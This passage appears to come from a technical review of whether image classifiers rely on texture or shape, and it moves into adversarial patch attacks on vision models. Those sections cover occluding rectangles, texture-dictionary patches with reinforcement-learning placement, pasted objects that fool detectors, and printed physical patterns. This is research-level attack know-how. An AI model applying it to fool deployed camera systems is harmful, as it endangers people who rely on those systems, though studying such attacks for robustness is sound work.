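Removing the background texture tripled the number of shape answers, with no change to the network. A white background also makes the outline stand out, which may be why it helped more than a landscape. In the last two rows, shrinking the object further made the network worse at recognising its shape, but the shape bias still rose slightly because texture answers fell even faster.

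So a low shape bias is not a fixed property of ResNet-50. But people shown the same texture-filled backgrounds still nearly always chose shape over texture, so the backgrounds can't explain why people differ from the network.

Wolff and Wolff think that networks generally rely on whichever cue covers more pixels and varies less. They trained ResNet-18 on pictures that each contained two marks on a black background, chosen from three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. When they then combined marks from different classes, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, the network tended to choose the class of the larger mark. Swapping the marks' sizes reversed the preference, and none of the three cue types (shape, texture or colour) had a lasting advantage. A mark had less influence if its colour varied during training or if it was missing from some of the pictures in its class.

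### Mugs, bathtubs and animal skins

Earlier evidence that texture can outweigh shape even without a textured background came from filled silhouettes that Baker and colleagues gave to VGG-19 in 2018. Wolff and Wolff reply that a silhouette loses the shape information inside the outline, such as the line of a leg in front of a body.

In a 2026 experiment that bears on this reply, Baker and colleagues took images of 100 three-dimensional computer models, ten from each of ten categories, at twelve angles against a black background. They then multiplied the grey values of each view by 100 different textures, which gave 120,000 pictures with natural shading. A second set of the same size had the same outlines and textures but no shading.

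The tests covered three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers. On average, the networks' answers matched the shape in 35% of the flat pictures and 46% of the shaded ones, and matched the texture in 27% and 19%. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% without shading and 69% with it, so it chose shape more often than texture even when the outline was the only cue to shape.

These pictures may favour shape as much as the older ones favour texture, though. The categories include mugs, bathtubs and phones, whose surfaces are not very distinctive, and people named the textures correctly only 56% of the time even when trying. In a harder test, Leclerc and colleagues rendered mugs and helmets with animal skins that covered only the object and kept the shading, yet ResNet-18 still mostly classified the objects by their skins. The choice of objects and surfaces can evidently determine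 whether shape or texture has more influence on the label.

Baker and colleagues also found that shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% for objects seen from unusual angles but left it at 95% for ordinary views. The networks gained 12 percentage points on ordinary views and 8 on unusual ones. Baker and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks use it as another surface pattern. The comparison is not quite fair, because people had almost no room to improve on ordinary views.

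Kim and colleagues tried to make a more balanced test. Their collection, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, are easy to recognise by shape, and ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, by texture. Each image contains only one of the two cues. The measure uses the rank r of the correct label among all 1,000 ImageNet labels:

sensitivity = average of 1/r over the images

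A network that ranks the right label first, second and fourth for three images scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. For ResNet-50 it is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The 0.49 shows that ResNet-50 can recognise both kinds of picture about equally well. It doesn't show which cue the network would follow if shape and texture conflicted, because they don't conflict in any of these pictures. Kim and colleagues also chose classes that people and networks could recognise, with shape and texture about equally easy overall, which partly explains why the result is near one half.

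### Accuracy without texture

Even a perfectly balanced conflict between shape and texture would not settle the second premise. In an ordinary image of an elephant, the skin and outline both indicate the same label. A network might classify by skin whenever the two disagree but still be able to identify the elephant without it. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

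They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and changed them in four ways:

- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly keeps strong edges.
- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To remove colour, they turned the picture grey.

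Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of words, with an extra button for "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the changed pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Less texture | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
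| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 76% | 80% | 22% | 86% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the pictures had less texture, and almost three quarters when they were cut into small pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

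The comparison depends on how much of each cue they removed. By their own measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Removing about half of one cue and four fifths of the other would produce unequal losses even in a network that relied on both equally. Kayyam (2026) similarly objects in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that neither cue is ever fully removed.

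Their measurements also give the shuffled pictures a perfect score for preserved texture, which is too high. The score, which can't exceed 1, compares contrast within small windows and the amount of fine detail in the whole picture. Cutting up a picture of a honeycomb hardly changes the contrast, and the new edges between pieces add fine detail. But the cuts break many of the hexagons, so a network that recognises honeycombs by their hexagons loses some of the texture it uses.

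Those new edges can cause errors by themselves. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of a shuffled picture on the unshuffled original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's score to 54%, while a real shuffle reduced it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the seams alone and 35% with the shuffle. So moving the pieces causes most of the loss, but the seams cause part of ResNet-50's.

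Most of the photographs were also unusually easy, because Burgert and colleagues mainly picked the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average score was 62% with reduced texture, compared with 80% in the table, and 24% after a 6 × 6 shuffle. Some of the difference may come from the finer labels, since a blurred terrier is easier to recognise as a dog than as the right kind of terrier.

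The ranking stayed the same after this change, and shuffling the pieces hurt performance more than the loss of texture did for 88% of the classes. Zebras, corn, guacamole and stone walls were among the classes that needed local shape least, which makes sense because their surfaces look much the same wherever the pieces go.

The size of the effect also depends slightly on how answers are scored. Burgert and colleagues marked an answer correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. If the right category only has to be the most probable one, the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 84% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 36% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. These figures are still evidence against the simple claim that the network depends on fine surface detail.

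### Where texture ends and local shape begins

The 6 × 6 grid cuts a 224 × 224 picture into pieces about 37 pixels wide. BagNets, the networks that classify from small regions and ignore their arrangement, do well with regions of 33 × 33 pixels. A region of that size fits inside one piece in only 5 of 37 positions in each direction, so the share of regions without a cut is about

(5/37)² ≈ 2%

With the 3 × 3 grid, the pieces are about 75 pixels wide and the share is (43/75)², or 33%.

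A network could therefore ignore overall shape, recognise objects from regions 33 pixels wide, and still lose most of its accuracy in the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues would call this reliance on local shape. Brendel and Bethge found much the same behaviour in their experiments with BagNets and scrambled photographs, which researchers often cite as evidence for texture bias.

The two groups separate texture from shape differently. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count parts of an object as shape. Geirhos and colleagues' written definition of shape also includes contours inside an object, so an eye or a wheel would count as shape. But their style-transfer method can treat eyes and wheels as texture, as it did with the parts of the chair. Burgert and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 may have followed local shape in the original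 experiment.

The dispute is therefore partly about terminology and partly about scale. The suppression test suggests that networks depend less on fine surface detail than on patterns the size of an eye or an ear. This fits the 2018 result in which VGG-19 still recognised silhouettes whose parts had been rearranged.

However, a high score on shuffled pictures does not show that a network uses overall shape, since shuffling destroys it. The modern training methods also give some networks practice with damaged pictures. The improved ResNet-50, for example, learned from photographs with rectangles erased or replaced by parts of other photographs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between such training pictures and the test pictures may have affected their results.

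Networks can also contain shape information that has little effect on their labels. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) examined the internal representations of convolutional networks and found that the networks learn most of their shape information in the first few passes through the training data and store it largely in the last few layers.

Baker and colleagues' 2026 work suggests something similar for a transformer. They retrained only the final layer of a ViT on their shaded pictures, leaving its features unchanged, and its accuracy at naming shapes rose from 62% to 98%. It reached 83% on flat outlines, which it was not retrained on. But the test showed the same 100 objects as the retraining, so the new layer may have learned to recognise those particular objects rather than shapes in general.

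### The same pieces in a different order

Testing whether a network can use the arrangement of parts requires pictures that differ only in that arrangement. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made 72 pairs of such pictures for *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Both pictures in a pair use the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

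They made the pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, the generator estimated the noise twice, once for a wolf with the pieces in one order and once for an elephant with the pieces in the other. Adding the two estimates pushed the picture towards both animals at once.

A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. There are nine categories, so guessing would succeed for 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, including these:

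| Network | Training | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, regions of 33 × 33 pixels | Labelled photographs | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a transformer | Pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 77.8% |

The best networks came close to the human score. The two ViT-B/16 networks have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 75.0%, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of a network's use of arrangement.

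Shape bias predicts the anagram score only somewhat better. Their correlation across the 86 networks was 0.64, so each explains about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias a great deal but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Kim and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape preference on the cue-conflict images but made no significant difference on their own images. A network can apparently learn to ignore misleading textures without getting better at putting parts together.

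Doshi and colleagues also confirmed the objection about backgrounds on a much larger group of networks. Removing the background texture from cue-conflict images raised shape bias in all 86. For ordinary networks, it raised shape bias as much as training on stylised pictures did.

The anagrams are also an imperfect test because they look like black paintings on a grey background. A network trained only on photographs may fail to recognise a painted wolf, however well it uses the arrangement of parts. SigLIP and DINOv2 were trained on far more varied pictures, which could account for some of their lead.

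A second experiment depends less on correct labels. Doshi and colleagues compared how similarly the networks represented the images in two pairs: a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces, and two wolves made from different pieces. In ResNet-50, the representations of the wolf and elephant were more alike than those of the two wolves in every layer. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer that scored 77.8% on the anagrams, the representations of the two wolves were more alike by the later layers.

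DINOv2 passes information about arrangement through long-range attention. When Doshi and colleagues allowed each tile in a middle layer to draw only on tiles one or two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply. Blocking only the nearby tiles made almost no difference.

An even larger comparison appeared in the journal iScience in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested people and more than 200 networks with different designs and training. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a surface, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. A third kind was filled with many small copies of objects, which kept the details inside each object but removed the usual overall outline.

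No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. One mistake was labelling cats as a "crossword puzzle", according to Rhein-Zeitung's report of the same title (2026). Black silhouettes are rare in photograph collections, so unfamiliarity probably contributes to the errors, as it may with the anagrams. The result is still hard to dismiss as a quirk of ResNet-50 or one training set.

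Supporters and critics of the texture hypothesis nearly agree about the role of local features. Burgert and colleagues, who reject the hypothesis, find that ordinary convolutional networks depend heavily on these features. Kayyam, who defends it, writes in the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that apparent shape bias typically reflects local fragments, not the structure of the whole object.

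### Training or design

The third premise is that the design of convolutional networks makes them rely on texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) compared the effects of design and training by training two network designs on several tasks. The tasks ranked in a similar order of resulting shape bias for both designs. Networks trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated relied on texture significantly less than networks trained on labels. Hermann and colleagues suggest this is because a texture that looks the same from every direction doesn't help a network detect rotation.

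They also increased shape bias by altering the training pictures, for example with blur, and concluded that the preference for texture is not built into the networks. Changing the networks' design had smaller or less consistent effects. A network with an added attention mechanism had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% without it. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. CORNet-R, whose recurrent connections feed a layer's output back into the network, scored highest, while the most brain-like of the three on a standard measure scored only 20.3%.

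Burgert and colleagues' results also suggest that the cues a network relies on depend on its training data. They trained ResNet-50 separately on ordinary photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite pictures. Reducing texture had little effect on performance for the ordinary photographs but greatly lowered it for the aerial ones, where fields and residential areas look like textures. For most of the medical collections, removing colour was especially harmful.

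In a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Kayyam argues that the networks' design is nevertheless the root cause of their preference for texture. Convolutional filters cover small areas, and pooling discards the exact positions of the features they detect, so the network loses the spatial relations that define overall shape. On this view, training on stylised images and similar remedies change the network's behaviour but not this mechanism, and the preference for texture returns when the data change.

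To isolate the effect of design, Kayyam trained small networks on 5,000 pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. Every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so the networks could tell them apart by either shape or texture. They classified new pictures of the same kind almost perfectly. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy fell sharply because the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the removal test both indicated that they relied more on texture.

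Convolution can't fully explain the preference for texture in this experiment, though. Kayyam also tested a vision transformer and a simple network with no convolutional filters, and both did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Pixel counts are an obvious candidate for another cause. A striped square has far more pixels in its stripes than along its edges, and in the texture-only test the pattern covered the entire picture. If Wolff and Wolff are right, any network should favour texture under these conditions.

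Kayyam's most direct evidence that a network's design affects its reliance on texture comes from a network that keeps only some of its units active at a time. Trained on the same data with the same method, it followed shape more often than the ordinary convolutional network. The improvement did not carry over to textured versions of handwritten digits and clothing pictures, and Kayyam presents it only as a proof of principle.

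A network's design does seem to limit what better training can achieve. In Burgert and colleagues' 6 × 6 shuffle, modern training raised ResNet-50's score from 28% to 62%, but EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, which also had elaborate training, scored only 24% and 22%.

The anagram results support a weaker version of Kayyam's claim. Training on stylised pictures makes a convolutional network classify by shape rather than texture much more often, so its preference for texture is not fixed. But this training barely improves the network's ability to recognise an arrangement of parts. A different kind of training raised the anagram score of the ViT-B/16 transformer design from 23.6% to 77.8%. It is less clear whether it could help a convolutional network as much, because the highest-scoring models in Doshi and colleagues' comparison were all transformers.

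## Grey rectangles, textures and pasted objects as patches

An attacker can cut a texture into small squares and search for the positions where they reduce a classifier's accuracy most. The attacker uses ready-made material, such as flat grey, a square of fur or a photograph of a traffic light, and chooses little more than where to put it, instead of optimising every pixel. Style transfer, by contrast, spreads a texture over a whole picture, and nobody selected the cue-conflict images for how well they cause mistakes.

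### Three rectangles on a face

Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, placed three rectangles on each photograph and set every pixel inside them to zero. They looked for arrangements that hid the correct label from the classifier while covering few pixels, and gave each arrangement θ a weight:

weight(θ) = (1 − p(correct label)) · exp(−O/σ²)

Here O is the number of covered pixels, and σ sets how heavily the area counts against an arrangement. Twelve numbers describe the arrangement, four for each rectangle. The search uses the Metropolis algorithm, a kind of random walk. At each step it shifts the twelve numbers slightly at random and accepts the shift if the weight rises. If the weight falls to 70% of its old value, for example, the algorithm accepts the shift with a probability of 70%. This helps it leave arrangements that no small shift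 would improve.

(The paper sets σ to 2,000. Taken literally, that hardly penalises area at all, since covering an entire 224 × 224 picture would lower the weight by only about 1%. The intended value was probably σ² = 2,000.)

Fairly small boxes made VGG-Face, a network that recognises people, mistake the actor Daniel Craig for the actress Anna Gunn. A box on the nose was often sufficient, which suggests that the network relies heavily on noses. Fawzi and Frossard give examples but no success rate, and they tested their ImageNet networks with geometric distortions, not rectangles.

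### Training an agent to place the rectangles

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, brought the rectangles to ImageNet and replaced the random walk with reinforcement learning. In this method a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high one. The agent is itself a small neural network, and the attack on a photograph goes like this:

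1. The agent picks the corners of three rectangles, one coordinate at a time. The probabilities for each pick depend on the earlier picks.
2. The attack paints the rectangles grey and runs the classifier on the result.
3. It computes the reward from the classifier's probabilities and the covered area.
4. It adjusts the agent's parameters so that well-rewarded picks become more probable, then starts again.

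For an untargeted attack, with A for the covered area, the reward is

r = ln(1 − p(true label)) − A/σ²

and for a targeted one it is

r = ln p(target label) − A/σ²

Suppose the rectangles lower the elephant's probability from 90% to 50%. The first term rises from ln 0.1 = −2.3 to ln 0.5 = −0.7, a gain of 1.6. Lowering the probability further to 10% adds only 0.6. Once the probability is fairly low, the agent therefore gains more by shrinking the rectangles than by lowering it further.

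The attack needs the classifier's probabilities but not its parameters, so it is a black-box attack. In a second version, the agent also picks a colour for each rectangle, which raises the number of choices from 12 to 21.

### Why grey can hide an elephant but not produce a cat

ResNet-50's class scores are averages over 49 cells, and a perfectly neutral grey would add nothing to any class. Take a photograph in which "Indian elephant" leads "tusker" by 5 in four cells on the head and trails it by 0.25 in the other 45. The elephant's total lead is

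4 × 5 − 45 × 0.25 = 8.75

Covering the four head cells with grey makes "tusker" the top label by 11.25. This is enough for an untargeted attack, and it works because the picture already contained evidence for another label.

Now suppose "elephant" scores 2 points higher than "tabby cat" in every cell. Each grey cell reduces the total lead by 2, so "elephant" stays ahead until grey covers the whole picture. An attacker who wants the label "tabby cat" has to add something that raises the score for "tabby cat".

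A plain rectangle can add evidence for a class, but only for the few classes that its long straight edges or its colour happen to suit. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2021), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, found that ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 tended to mistake pictures with such edges for trucks. When they removed the trucks from the data and retrained the networks, the networks tended to label pictures with rectangles on them as boats.

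Textured obstructions impair classifiers more than untextured ones, even when nobody has optimised them. *OASIC* (2026) found that vegetation and rubble in front of an object impaired a classifier more than smoke or plain grey did.

### Thirty textures for each class

Yang and colleagues supplied the missing evidence with a dictionary of textures, which they describe by Gram matrices. A layer's Gram matrix is the table of sums G(i, j) that style transfer uses to measure textures such as elephant skin, with one entry for each pair of filters i and j. An entry with i = j measures how strongly filter i's pattern appears across the whole picture.

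The dictionary takes four steps to build:

1. For each training photograph, a Grad-CAM map of the network VGG19 marks the regions that support the label. Yang and colleagues mask out the rest, so that the textures for "lionfish" come from the fish and not from the water.
2. They compute the Gram matrices of four VGG19 layers, which gives 348,160 numbers per photograph.
3. They sort the photographs of each class into 30 groups with similar numbers and take the average of each group.
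4. For each average, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels over 10,000 steps until its Gram matrices match.

The 1,000 ImageNet classes yield 30,000 texture images, which an attacker has to make only once.

The agent now picks five numbers to place a patch. Two give its position in the photograph, one selects a texture from the target class, and two specify which part of that texture to cut out. The patches are squares of a fixed size, so the reward no longer needs a penalty for area. The attack trains another agent for each additional patch until it succeeds or reaches a limit. A square of tabby fur raises the cat score in the cells it covers, and the attack searches for the piece of fur and the position that raise it most.

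### How much of the picture the patches cover

Yang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, of which ResNet-50 labelled 72.8% correctly beforehand. In the untargeted attacks, each photograph could use up to 10,000 queries, which are single runs of the classifier:

| Untargeted attack | Accuracy left | Average area covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and Frossard's search, grey | 0.4% | 18.1% | 10,000 |
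| Agent, grey | 0.0% | 6.6% | 9,659 |
| Agent, coloured | 0.0% | 5.4% | 9,681 |
| Agent, up to 8 textured patches of 2% each | 0.3% | 3.1% | 983 |

All four attacks made the classifiers mislabel almost every picture. The textures' main advantage was that they needed less area and fewer queries. On a 224 × 224 picture, a square patch covering 3.1% of the area is about 39 × 39 pixels, while the older search's 18.1% is about 95 × 95.

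Targeted attacks had up to 50,000 queries, and here the kind of patch made a much bigger difference:

| Targeted attack | Chosen label | Average area covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and Frossard's search, grey | 23.2% | 71.5% | 50,000 |
| Agent, coloured | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Agent, up to 10 textured patches of 2% each | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| Agent, up to 10 textured patches of 4% each | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |

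The 10.0% in the last row corresponds to a square of about 71 × 71 pixels. DenseNet, ResNeXt and MobileNet gave similar results.

In the second row, the agent reached about the same success rate with a quarter of the area, so plain patches don't need to cover 71.5% of the picture to succeed that often. The low success rate seems to come from the plain patches, and the large area from the way Fawzi and Frossard's method searches.

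The textures matter more than the reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues ran the older random search with the texture dictionary, the classifier gave the chosen label to 99.8% of photographs, with patches covering 10.9% of the picture. These results nearly matched the agent's, but the random search needed 14,345 queries instead of 8,643.

Ready-made textures are still weaker than optimised pixels when space is short. *Sparse-RS* (2020) limited PatchAttack to a single patch on each photograph and compared it with methods that optimise the pixels as well as the position. The table gives the results for ResNet:

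| Attack | 20 × 20 patch, any wrong label | 40 × 40 patch, chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack textures | 49.0% | 6.0% |
| Optimised pixels, black-box | 79.5% | 55.6% |
| Optimised pixels, white-box | 82.2% | 94.8% |

A 40 × 40 patch covers 3.2% of the picture, less than half the area that the textures covered in the targeted attacks above. PatchAttack compensates for its weaker patches by covering more of the picture.

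Yang and colleagues argue that their textures transfer between networks better than optimised patches do. They used VGG19's gradients to optimise a patch for each class. With these patches, VGG19 gave the chosen label on 98.2% of photographs, but the four other networks did so on at most 1.7%. The textures also come from VGG19 and succeed almost every time. But the comparison favours the textures, because PatchAttack queries each new network thousands of times to find the best pieces and positions, while the optimised patches were tested without such a search.

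### A shape-trained network under attack

If these patches work because networks rely more on texture than on shape, a network that relies more on shape should resist them. To test this, Yang and colleagues attacked a network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings.

| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Shape-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, up to 8 patches: accuracy left | 0.3% | 0.2% |
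| Area covered | 3.10% | 3.17% |
| Targeted, up to 10 patches of 2%: chosen label | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Area covered | 7.80% | 8.36% |
| Targeted, up to 10 patches of 4%: chosen label | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Area covered | 9.97% | 10.31% |

The attacks on the shape-trained network covered 2% to 7% more area and took 5% to 11% more queries, which is hardly any protection.

It is doubtful, though, that this network classified mainly by shape. Before the attack it labelled 73.7% of the photographs correctly, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-50. (The paper's text gives 77.7%.) Geirhos and colleagues' network with a known high shape bias was much less accurate than the ordinary one. Only the network that finished its training on unaltered photographs was more accurate than the ordinary one, and its shape bias is unknown. If Yang and colleagues used that network, their result shows that some training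 on repainted pictures does not help against textured patches, but it is little evidence about a network that does classify by shape.

Even a strong preference for shape might not help much. The deepest of the four VGG19 layers used to make the textures has a receptive field of 84 × 84 pixels, while a patch that covers 4% of the picture is only 45 pixels wide. Such a "texture" can therefore contain a whole eye or fin, which a network could recognise by its shape. Shape bias is also an average over unoptimised pictures, and an attacker can try thousands of arrangements to find an exception.

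Adversarially trained networks are more shape-biased than ordinary ones, according to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020). Yang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network that also had extra layers to filter noise out of its features. Plain coloured rectangles made it mislabel every image it had previously labelled correctly. They covered 0.48% of the picture on average, the area of a square about 15 or 16 pixels wide. The attack had needed eleven times that area on the ordinary ResNet-50.

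The same network was a little harder to push towards a chosen label than ResNet-50. Up to ten textured patches, each covering 4% of the picture, succeeded on 94.6% of photographs and covered 13.4% of the picture, compared with 99.7% and 10.0% for ResNet-50. The pattern was sharper in *ImageNet-Patch*, which tested ready-made optimised patches on 127 networks. Adversarially trained networks lost the correct label about as often as ordinary ones but almost never gave the label that the patch was designed to produce. The ability to resist misleading image content seems to be separate from the ability to cope with missing content.

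Later work found something that does help. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, ran an untargeted version of PatchAttack with up to four textured patches and at most 10% of the picture covered:

| Network and extra training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAug (random distortions) | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, MixUp (two photographs blended together) | 31.5% |
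| ResNet-50, CutMix | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix and RandAug | 52.4% |
| DeiT-S, a transformer, with all three | 47.7% |

CutMix replaces a rectangle of one training photograph with the matching rectangle of another, so the network learns to classify images that contain foreign rectangles. The ordinary ResNet-50 and the transformer had almost the same accuracy on clean images, but the transformer looked far more robust until ResNet-50 was trained in a similar way. The attack was evidently weaker than the original, which had left ResNet-50 with 0.3% accuracy, so these figures are more useful for comparing networks than for measuring their safety.

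CutMix does not seem to work by making networks prefer shape. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett trained smaller networks on small photographs, with and without CutMix, and tested them on cue-conflict images. Their results correspond to a shape bias of 31% with CutMix and 29% without, a difference well within the variation between training runs. So training can apparently make a network much more resistant to patches while barely changing its preference for texture, although no single experiment measured both in the same network.

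The evidence is mixed on whether shape bias helps a network resist faint noise. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised photographs resisted such noise better than one trained on ordinary photographs alone. But *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found the best resistance in adversarially trained networks that balanced shape and texture, not in those with the strongest shape bias. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) calls the idea that shape bias increases robustness only a hypothesis.

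Texture bias therefore explains patch attacks only partly, at best. It may help explain why a classifier treats a square of fur as evidence for a cat, but grey rectangles with no texture also make classifiers lose the correct label, and an optimised patch can exploit any local pattern that produces an extreme score.

### A traffic light that turns a bee into a fly

Ordinary photographs of an object, such as a fly, hardly work as patches for getting that object's label. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, pasted resized photographs of a target class into other pictures, covering a sixteenth of the area. ResNet-50 gave the target class an average probability of only 0.24%.

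The grid of 49 cells suggests why. A sixteenth of the picture is about three cells. If the elephant score is 2 higher than the fly score in each of the other 46, the fly score has to be about 31 higher in each of those three to overtake it, and ordinary photographs seldom produce a difference that large.

Casper and colleagues wanted patches that were both effective and recognisable. They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, and adjusted the numbers inside the generator instead of the pixels, so that the result would still look like a picture of something. The quantity they minimised contained several terms:

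- a term that falls as ResNet-50 becomes more confident in the target class, averaged over many photographs, positions and transformations;
- a penalty for fine-grained noise;
- terms that push the patch to look realistic and to resemble some definite class, but not the target.

Casper and colleagues call a patch disguised if ResNet-50, shown the patch alone, does not give it the target label. They collected 250 disguised patches for each method, and those made with the generator raised the target's probability more than those made by optimising pixels directly. The selection probably disadvantaged the pixel patches, because it excluded any patch that worked by looking like its target to the network. The researchers also printed their ten best patches out of 100 and photographed them beside nine everyday objects. The target class's probability averaged 31% but varied widely between photographs.

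The recognisable patches suggested which visual features influence the network's labels. Patches that made it label bees as flies often contained colourful balls. Casper and colleagues guessed that a real object with coloured circles might have the same effect, so they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had labelled the original photograph "bee" with 55% confidence, and it labelled the edited one "fly" with 97% confidence.

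They allowed up to ten natural objects in this attack, and the published examples are the six with the largest effect out of 50 bee photographs, so the numbers show what can happen but not how often. Still, the traffic light has neither the texture nor the outline of a fly, so the network had learned a connection between classes and objects that neither property describes well.

### The elephant in the living room

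A pasted object can also affect how a model identifies objects that it does not touch. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in a photograph of a living room. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. In some versions the detector no longer found a cup and a book, and the label on a chair changed to "couch".

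Nobody optimised the elephant's pixels. The only search was to try different positions, which usually gave about a thousand versions of each photograph.

To see how common such effects are, Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted objects into 29 photographs and compared the boxes around the other objects before and after. Their score is 1 if every box keeps its label and exact position, and falls when boxes move, change label, appear or vanish. It fell below 0.5 in 20.6% of the pasted object's positions, and in most of these the object partly covered something else. Among positions where it covered none of the other detected objects, the share was 4.5%, so effects at a distance do occur but are much rarer than the living-room pictures suggest.

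Rosenfeld and colleagues think that the main cause is interference between features. A detector classifies what is inside a rectangular box, so pixels from the background and from neighbouring objects also influence the label. Large receptive fields bring in pixels from outside the box as well. They tested this on a partly hidden cat that a detector had labelled "zebra":

1. They erased everything outside the cat's box, and the label stayed "zebra".
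2. They also erased the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, and the label became "cat".
3. They then put random noise outside the box, and the label became "dog".

This is only one picture, but it shows that pixels both inside and outside the box can change the label. Another possible cause is a clean-up step in which detectors discard boxes that overlap a more confident one. If the pasted object hides what was in the more confident box, the detector can keep a box it would have discarded, and that box can then cause others to be discarded. Unusual combinations, such as an elephant in a living room, can't be the only cause, because copying an object to another place in the same photograph caused similar errors. The unnaturally sharp edges of cut-out objects may also cause errors on their own.

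Grounding DINO, a newer detector, looks for whatever a written prompt describes. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to add objects to street photographs instead of pasting in cut-outs. Whether the detector missed an object depended more on where the object was than on what it was. In one scene, the generator added a robot at random positions on the road, and the detector repeatedly missed it in the same area.

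## Printed patterns on real objects and in front of deployed cameras

An attacker who puts a printed pattern on a real object cannot set the exact value of every pixel, as they could by editing an image file, because the printer, the lighting and the camera all change the pattern before it reaches the model.

The model behind a deployed camera may not be a classifier, and news reports often confuse classifiers with object detectors and depth estimators. A classifier usually gets an image already cropped to a single object. An object detector searches a whole scene, so an attacker can try to make it miss an object entirely. A depth estimator only estimates how far away things are, without labeling them. A pattern that misleads one kind of system may have no effect on the others.

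### What printing and viewing do to a pattern

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, measured how much a printer distorts a pattern. They could make a face-recognition network misidentify people every time by editing image files, adding noise that changed the face's pixels by an average of 1.7 levels. Printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by an average of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as much, so printing the noise would probably obscure it. This is why physical attacks mostly use strong, visible patterns.

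Printers can't reproduce every colour, and cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Sharif and colleagues therefore penalised unprintable colours and sharp differences when they computed their patterns.

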